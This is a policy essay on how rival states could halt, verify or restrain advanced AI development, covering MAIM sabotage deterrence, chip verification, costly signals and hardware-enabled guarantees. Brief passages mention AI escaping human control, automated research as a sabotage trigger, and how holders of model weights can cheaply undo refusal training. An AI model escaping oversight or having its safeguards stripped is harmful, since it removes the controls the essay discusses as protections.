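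Counting chips would miss some kinds of progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025. Its developers relied partly on better algorithms and needed much less computing infrastructure than American companies did. A leading state could keep working on algorithms during a halt and use them as soon as it ended.

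Inspectors who looked more closely might learn enough to help their government plan an attack, as Iran could fear in 2026. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so verification would require access to both economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose standards would make military systems recognizable, for example through distinct hardware. This would expose fewer secrets, but it would limit only military uses, so both sides could still develop more capable AI.

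Even if both states honored a halt, the leader would keep its advantage. The follower might accept this if it feared that advanced AI could escape human control, since a leader with the same fear would have less reason to cheat. RAND has modeled the decision to speed up AI development as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

### Paying a rival to stop

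The follower might also halt in return for access to the leader's AI or a share of the profits. In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), the political scientist William Spaniel describes a similar deal over nuclear weapons. He argues that a state may give up building the weapons in return for regular concessions, and that its rival has a reason to keep making them because the state could still build the weapons later.

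Suppose a country would get 0.5 of some prize in each of ten periods if it built the bomb and 0.2 if it did not, and that building would cost 1. Building is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the country should prefer a deal that gives it slightly more than 0.4 per period. Its rival also does better under this deal than by conceding 0.5. If the rival broke the deal after two periods, the country could still build. Over the remaining eight periods, building would be worth 4 − 1 = 3 and not building 1.6, so the rival should expect the country to build and should therefore keep the deal. But if the pause had raised the cost of building to 3, building would be worth only 1, less than the 1.6 from not building, and the rival could safely break the deal.

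The assurance problem is more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that halts its bomb program for ten years can still build a working bomb afterward, but a ten-year halt in AI development could leave it ten years behind a leader that never stopped. To hold the leader to its promise of restraint, the follower would need to keep enough chips, researchers and current knowledge to catch up. But the more it kept, the less the leader would gain from the halt.

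Access at least gives the follower regular evidence of good faith, because the follower would notice at once if the leader cut it off. The follower would find it harder to tell whether the leader was sharing its best systems, or had built hidden ways to spy into them. Brundage suggests offering rivals early access to the commercial benefits of AI, and making their access to new chips conditional on safety and security standards. The supplier might be able to switch off the chips remotely after a confirmed violation. This would strengthen the threat, but a complying state would have to trust the supplier not to switch off its chips in an unrelated dispute.

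### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using threats to enforce limits on AI development. They expected great powers to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to make its owner dominant, and wanted to turn this danger into stable deterrence. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

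The clearest trigger for sabotage under the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting work on smarter-than-human AI, quotes Hendrycks's example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. The sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to open attacks on AI facilities or even on targets unrelated to AI.

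A state that kept to a limit on AI development would need assurance that its rival was also complying and would not sabotage it anyway.

MAIM handles the first without requiring much trust. Each state leaves its AI projects visible and open to attack, so either could respond if the other cheated, as in the nuclear balance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. They also doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

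That protection lasts only while sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would work now, because data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, laboratories have weak security, and supply chains are fragile. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might also be able to block the attack. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries down but never stopped AI development. A follower that had complied might therefore only be able to delay a leader that cheated.

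MAIM does less to assure a state that it will be safe if it complies. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend talks to clarify the lines, a known ladder of escalation, and inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, all of which would help. But TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also presented MAIM to American readers as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. The wider strategy behind MAIM includes keeping the United States competitive and limiting the spread of advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington would move the line whenever China began to catch up.

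### Why comply, if sabotage costs no more?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that a state would lose its AI program whether it halted or suffered sabotage, so the threat might not deter it. The earlier rule, that (*t* − *a*)*C* must exceed *v*, leads to the same conclusion. If the target would lose its program through either punishment or compliance, *C* equals *v*, and *t* − *a* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible even if the threat is certain and the assurance is perfect.

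Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. If states threaten only especially risky methods, such as a recursion, a rival has a reason to choose safer ones and can keep the rest of its program. Suppose automated research is worth 30 to a state, and sabotage would do it 60 in harm because it would also damage its ordinary AI work. If the state expects sabotage with probability 0.8 when it automates research and 0.1 when it does not, automating adds 0.7 × 60 = 42 in expected harm. That is more than the 30 it would gain, so it does not automate. This is a good answer for a narrow limit, but not for a demand to stop all advanced AI.

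They also argue that a state that pressed ahead would have to spend heavily to protect its projects, and that it would confirm its hostile intentions if it also refused to negotiate. But a state might protect its projects simply because it did not believe it would be safe if it complied. Mazarr wants the United States to protect and disperse its AI facilities so that nobody expects an attack to succeed, and wants both powers to promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller likewise recommend making the AI industry more resilient without slowing American progress in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). The disagreement is partly about whether a rival would see such protection as defense or as preparation to race ahead, and the protection could be both.

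### Unclear lines and poor visibility

Many critics think the rival states would struggle to see who had crossed the line. AI Frontiers' essay on MAIM, by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons:

- Chips and data centers are incomplete measures of progress.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Work is spread across many laboratories.
- Spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology.

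Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a push toward superintelligence. The United States could also miss an important new model design. Both errors weaken coercion. False alarms raise the risk of sabotage for a state that complies (*a*), and missed violations lower it for a state that cheats (*t*). If poor visibility raised *a* from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowered *t* from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example, crossing the line would add only 0.3 × 60 = 18 in expected harm. The state would now cross it, although sabotage would be just as destructive as before.

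The line is also blurred. MIRI notes that a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Developers can also improve a model after training in ways they did not foresee. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, so a state could move toward full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A target could therefore get past a coercer's line using Fearon's small slices, the same tactic a coercer could use to take power from the target.

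Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond, and that if it took less, states could agree on earlier lines. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. Courts likewise enforce laws that use inexact words like "reasonable".

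The cyberattack example is more convincing about threats than about assurances. A government that wants to avoid American retaliation knows it can do so by not attacking the power grid. An AI laboratory has no such obvious way to stay safe, short of giving up ordinary and profitable work. An ambiguous red line may make a rival cautious, but the rival cannot be sure that caution will protect it.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM relies on disrupting projects in advance, so it does not require retaliation or even knowing who carried out an attack. Anonymous sabotage may well discourage a state from building something dangerous, but a coercer that can sabotage without getting caught can also break its promise to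 spare a state that complies, with little damage to its reputation.

MIRI argues that the plan to obtain better information is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that pressure will persuade rivals to accept transparency gradually, and they expect governments to do little about verification without that pressure.

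MIRI would draw the line much earlier, such as at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Inspectors could see these activities more easily, so fewer complying states would be punished by mistake. But the target would also have to give up many other benefits of AI. MIRI therefore thinks it could help to combine the threat with believable promises to share benefits, which would raise the same difficulties as paying a rival to stop.

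### Warnings instead of threats

The technology researcher Eric Drexler proposes a gentler kind of pressure in *Coercive Cooperation*. He would press a rival to accept an arrangement that makes both sides safer, in which AI helps design defensive weapons and systems for verifying what each side has. The arms race would turn toward defense, and neither country would have to stop developing AI.

Drexler uses Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat commits a state to a punishment it might not otherwise want to carry out, such as a nuclear strike to defend an ally. A warning describes what will happen anyway, such as a country defending its own territory. Drexler would warn a rival that an AI arms race could destroy them both. Such a warning needs less assurance than a threat of sabotage, because the coercer does not have to promise to withhold a punishment, but the target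 still has to believe the coercer will give up the race too.

Drexler's own numbers show why that is difficult. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each could gain or lose 100, which averages 0 if the odds are even. In this version of the game, each state does better by seeking domination, whatever the other does, although Drexler thinks confident, well-informed states would choose cooperation.

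Verification could change the result. Suppose each side had a 50 percent chance of catching the other's bid for domination in time to return to the arms race, which is worth 0 on average. Betraying a cooperative rival would then be worth only 50, and each side would do better by cooperating if it thought the other was at least 53 percent likely to cooperate too. So imperfect verification might be enough, but only if a state that caught its rival cheating could recover in time.

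### What governments have proposed

On November 30, 2026, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction, the development MAIM is mainly meant to prevent. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Those subjects include neither a halt to AI development nor penalties for countries that break the rules.

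China's stated policy leaves more room for shared rules than for a one-sided halt. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to AI Frontiers. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct others. In the same document, it called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2025, China also proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

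Beijing could therefore accept Burnham's principle without giving up its own program. Checking that no country's AI was improving itself without human direction would be harder to agree on, because foreign inspectors would probably have to look inside the laboratories that China and the United States most want to keep secret.

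## Proposals for an AI leader to bind itself

A state that leads in AI could also try to reassure a rival by limiting what it can do with its lead. The most detailed plan of this kind is Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy.

The promise is narrow. It would protect China's existence as an independent state, for example, but not its claims to islands or its access to advanced chips. The United States could keep developing AI as fast as it liked, so it would give up less than it would under a halt. The promise also addresses the fear most likely to lead to a preventive war.

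Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first is the power shift problem described earlier, that the gains from dominance may far exceed any penalty the two sides agree on today. The second is what they call the type shift problem. Models of signaling usually assume that a state's "type", meaning what it privately wants, stays the same. But governments change hands, and leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so past conduct gives a rival only limited evidence of how anyone would use it.

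### Four kinds of costly signal

An aggressive government would offer a private assurance as readily as a peaceful government would, because doing so costs nothing. A costly signal is supposed to be more informative because a state with other intentions would find it too costly to send. Patell and Guest use Kai Quek's classification of these signals, which sorts them by when the state bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

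| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Traditional example | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon | A public pledge to respect rivals' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilizing troops | Paying for research on making AI follow rules |
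| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad | Funding that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Handing over assets that it gets back if it keeps its promise |

A state cannot show that it is peaceful by spending money that it would lose whatever it did later. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leading state 20, and dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because a war now would also make it lose the chance to dominate later. It would therefore match any sum that the restrained leader was willing to spend, then wait for its chance to dominate.

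A determined state usually has more reason than a bluffing one to accept a loss to signal that its threat is serious. But when the signal is meant to support a promise of restraint, the state that the rival should fear has more reason to accept the loss.

This result depends on both kinds of leader losing the same amount. An aggressive leader would lose more by scrapping weapons that are useful only for attack, so scrapping them could reveal something about a leader's intentions. But a leader that expected AI to give it much better weapons might lose little by giving up the old ones.

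### How large a penalty, and how much doubt

In Patell and Guest's model, the leader sends a signal and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Let V be what an aggressive leader would gain by using it, and m the penalty for breaking its promise. The leader keeps the promise only if

m ≥ V

A penalty, whether a damaged reputation or the loss of assets, restrains a leader only if it is at least as large as what the leader stands to gain by breaking its promise. If the leader stands to gain 100, a penalty of 60 is too small. A penalty of 100 is enough, but others still cannot tell what the leader wants, because aggressive and restrained leaders would then behave alike.

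If the penalty is too small, the rival has to rely on the leader's character. Suppose the rival is sure that the leader is restrained today but sees a chance p that it will turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. War now would cost the rival c, and domination later would cost it B. Waiting therefore costs it pB on average, and it holds back only if

p ≤ c/B

With c at 20 and B at 100, the rival can tolerate a one-in-five chance that the leader will turn aggressive. Even if the risk were only 5 percent a year, the cumulative risk would pass one in five during the fifth year.

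A penalty of at least V would also prevent this danger, because it would restrain the leader even after the change. The type shift problem matters when the penalty is too small, or when a new leader wants dominance more than anyone had expected.

The rule for p also treats the leader's future advantage as certain. Patell and Guest think a real rival would doubt that AI could provide such an advantage, or that the United States would get it first. A rival that saw only a 40 percent chance of the United States becoming able to dominate it could tolerate a 50 percent chance that American leaders would want to, since 0.4 × 0.5 is again one in five. Measures well short of a full guarantee might therefore still prevent a war.

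### Rules built into AI

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. The government could also adopt a public process for changing the rule, audit any removal of it, and restrict models without it to very few people.

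In this modest form, the rule would constrain the government slightly, because dropping it would take visible steps. In a much stronger form, no American AI system would help destroy another state, whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, meaning an act that makes a later act nearly impossible. Delaney adds that the AI would have to block attempts to build a successor without the safeguard, and he suspects that the United States would be reluctant to go that far.

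China could read the published rules and test public models, but it could not test classified ones. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. China would therefore need evidence that the American military was using an unaltered model and had no secret models.

A model that obeyed the rule and refused to design a disarming weapon might still help invent the sensors and materials that engineers needed to build one. A rule that each AI passed on to its successors would also be hard to correct if it contained a mistake, and someone could use the same method to lock in worse principles.

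Limits built into chips might be harder to remove. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second processor to AI chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could prove certain facts about how the owner used the chip without exposing private data, and could block forbidden uses. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain how this could bind a state. If the chips accepted new rules only when several governments had signed them, the United States could not drop a rule alone. It could go back to making ordinary chips, but its rivals would have time to react.

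A rival would need to trust the design of the chips and inspect some of them for tampering. In the worst failure, one state would secretly learn to unlock its own chips and could then refuse to sign any change that would unlock everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

The rules would also be hard to write, because the danger often lies in how people use a calculation, not in the calculation itself. And the technology is immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the mechanisms treaties would need most, including on-chip meters and hardware off-switches, as still in research and development.

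### What inspectors could miss

Limits on known chips do not reassure a rival that suspects the leader has hidden others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. They are more optimistic about monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment used to produce them.

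Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts (roughly enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) by their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

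Deliberate hiding makes the task harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A site with 100,000 chips would hold about 0.5 percent of the world total. Inspectors might therefore be able to show that most of a leader's computing power follows the rules, but not that all of it does. Whether that is enough depends on how much a small site can do, which keeps increasing as algorithms improve.

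*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center and the outside world, so that the two sides would not need a processor they both trust. This could make declared data centers easier to check, but inspectors would still have to find the undeclared ones.

### Laws and procedures

Several of Patell and Guest's proposals would involve more people in a decision to attack. Congress could require the president to consult it, or get its approval, before using force against another state. It could also set a fixed deadline for reporting covert action, end the president's power to restrict information beyond 180 days, and require notice to more committees. The Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons from most of the lawmakers who oversee secret programs, and adopt a written policy against first strikes.

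These measures address the type shift problem better than the power shift problem. A president can change his mind overnight, while a majority in Congress usually takes longer to change. But the political penalty for ignoring Congress would probably still be much smaller than the gains from dominance, and presidents have found ways around the existing war-powers law.

A rival could read a new law and follow the public debates, but it could not attend secret briefings. The reforms might also alarm it, because a special rule for AI-derived weapons could suggest that the United States was about to have some. Patell and Guest think this risk is probably worth taking, because such a rule would be only weak evidence of a weapon that could disarm a rival.

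They also recommend appointing officials with a record of restraint and holding regular talks with rivals. A state can easily hold talks whatever it intends, so they prove little about American intentions, but the United States can use them to learn whether its other measures are working. Repeated assurances also give a rival newer evidence than a pledge made years earlier by people who have since left office.

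### Computing power as a hostage

The United States could hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked a rival. If the assets were money, it would be hard to decide when to return them, since an aggressive government could wait for repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States would keep many of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

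This would be among the easier measures to check. Inspectors could count the chips, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to confirm their location remotely by timing their replies to trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometers of the server.

Making the hostage valuable enough would be harder. AI could make the United States so rich that losing the deposited chips would hardly matter, and chips lose value as better ones come out. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or even using prized historical artifacts, which AI would not make more abundant.

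The host might also fail to act, because it would have to destroy the chips, its most valuable source of leverage, and anger a country that had just shown it could defeat a major power. If an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominance and thinks the host is only 50 percent likely to destroy the chips, they would have to be worth 200 to restrain it. The leader could also try to recapture the chips by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at about the same time.

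Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses the related idea of deliberately leaving American AI facilities open to attack. He notes that this reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. The plan is hard to carry out because many private companies own these facilities, and it conflicts with protecting them.

### Weapons that can only defend

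In 1986 Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on attacking. Such a weapon might fire only after sensing an enemy attack. A simpler version would use geofencing to disable a missile when it entered another country's airspace. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but these locks restrain individual officers, not the state.

Shields would reassure China only if Chinese inspectors confirmed that the limits worked, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States was not building unrestricted weapons as well. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal.

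The owner could try to trick its own shields by faking an attack, and an enemy could try to hide a real one. Patell and Guest point out that each side would have reason to push for tests it secretly knew how to fool. A geofence is less vulnerable because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

Aarne and Petrie imagine drones whose AI refuses to take part in offensive action, but call this one of their most speculative ideas. They also ask whether a strike on missile launchers inside enemy territory would count as defense.

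An American missile defense that stopped every Chinese missile could be dangerous even if it could not itself be used to attack, because it would remove China's ability to retaliate if the United States attacked with other weapons.

### Automatic penalties

A machine could also punish the United States, for example by cutting power to important military data centers when it detected an American first strike. The punishment would then not depend on a foreign host to act. The snapback procedure in the 2015 Iran agreement was similar, since sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

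A rival would need to inspect the trigger and trust its sensors. Americans would worry that a malfunction or forged evidence could shut down their own defenses. If the chance of a false alarm were 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one over a decade would be 18 percent. An emergency override would reduce that danger, but an aggressive government could use it too. The United States could also build new systems without a trigger.

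Patell and Guest admit that hostages, shields and automatic penalties lie far outside normal policy, and they doubt that the United States would accept them today. They suggest combining several weaker measures instead. This helps most if the measures fail for different reasons. If three measures each had an independent 40 percent chance of failing, all three would fail only about 6 percent of the time. But an AI that could break into almost any computer might defeat chip locks, shields and automatic penalties together.

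### Preserving a balance of AI power

The leading state could instead avoid getting too far ahead. Aarne and Petrie distinguish promises to respect a rival's sovereignty from promises to preserve the balance of power. To preserve the balance, states could cap the computing power used for AI, share access to the best models, run a joint project, or enable each bloc to switch off much of the other's AI hardware.

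They expect the leader to prefer a promise about sovereignty, because the leader could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. The follower would have reason to demand a balance while it still had leverage, because it might be too weak to object if it waited until someone invented an unforeseen weapon.

A balance deals with the power shift problem directly, since the follower would not have to trust a much stronger state. But each side would still have to believe that the other would not break the agreement and race ahead. Aarne and Petrie calculate that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in a race could deter cheating if the advantages of cheating were moderate.

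A simplified version of their calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If cheating first gives a 75 percent chance of winning, it is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11 percent reduces that to 1, the same as keeping the existing balance. But if a state thought winning was worth 10, the risk would have to be about 87 percent. A government that expects winning to bring lasting dominance would therefore be hard to keep in the agreement.

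*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that states' incentives to join an agreement may depend heavily on the size of this lead. The United States would give up more by agreeing to a balance if it were several years ahead.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends a smaller first step, in which the United States and China would tell each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their internal systems have become. This could help both governments prepare for inspections and decide when to limit AI together. But either side could also use the locations to plan an attack.

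### Strategies that ask for less trust

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines a mutual promise not to attack each other's AI programs with better intelligence about rival programs, continued American investment in AI, and a broad effort to make society harder to disrupt. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, and the two countries could cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

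Mazarr's promise would address a follower's fear that the leader will attack when the follower is about to catch up. It would not cover what the leader could do with its advantage if the follower never caught up. Mazarr thinks this matters less because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. If he is wrong, continued American investment might widen the gap that China fears.

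Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy depends even less on promises. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race turns out, without trying to win it or slow it down. This could make a preventive attack on the United States look pointless, but it gives China little reason to feel safe. China would be safer if it followed a similar strategy and kept its own ability to retaliate.

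In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" differently, to mean a foreign policy that favors investment, trade and diplomacy over military action. They argue that nuclear deterrence already keeps the United States secure, so a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it was large enough to threaten the American homeland.

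Such a policy could reassure rivals over time by giving the United States a better record, but it would not bind a future president. Lonergan and Jensen acknowledge that American military operations seemed to be increasing. They welcome the prospect of replacing military personnel with drones, which would save money but leave fewer people able to refuse an unlawful order.

Mueller makes a less demanding proposal, that the United States avoid exaggerating the military value of advanced AI. A rival that doubts AI will bring dominance needs less reassurance. But he acknowledges that AI companies influence people's expectations more than the government does, and that they have a reason to promise investors dramatic results.

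### Would restraint give too much away?

One objection is that the United States would lose leverage by reassuring its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that reassurance would benefit the United States, because a preventive war would be very damaging even if it won. They add that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

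The proposed promise to spare China's government is narrow and would also leave most American leverage intact. The United States could still use its wealth and technology in disputes over trade or territory, and threaten to retaliate. Under the rule used throughout, that a target complies only if doing so makes it much safer, the promise could even make other American demands more effective if China believed it.

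An exception for self-defense would need careful wording, because a future government could attack China and claim to be defending an ally. The Trump administration partly justified bombing Iran in 2025 this way.

Rivals might also demand more once the United States showed it could bind itself. China could ask for chips that would not support American forces near Taiwan, for example, and threaten American data centers if the United States refused. Patell and Guest treat this as an open problem and recommend looking for mechanisms that protect only reasonable interests, such as sovereignty. A rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments would be easier to keep narrow than a general power to switch off American chips.

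Washington would then worry, as states facing coercion usually do, that one concession will lead to another. It could ask for something in return, such as a Chinese promise not to sabotage American AI. Patell and Guest leave two-sided arrangements for future research, but holding chips abroad could suit such an arrangement, because the host could return the chips if China broke its promise.
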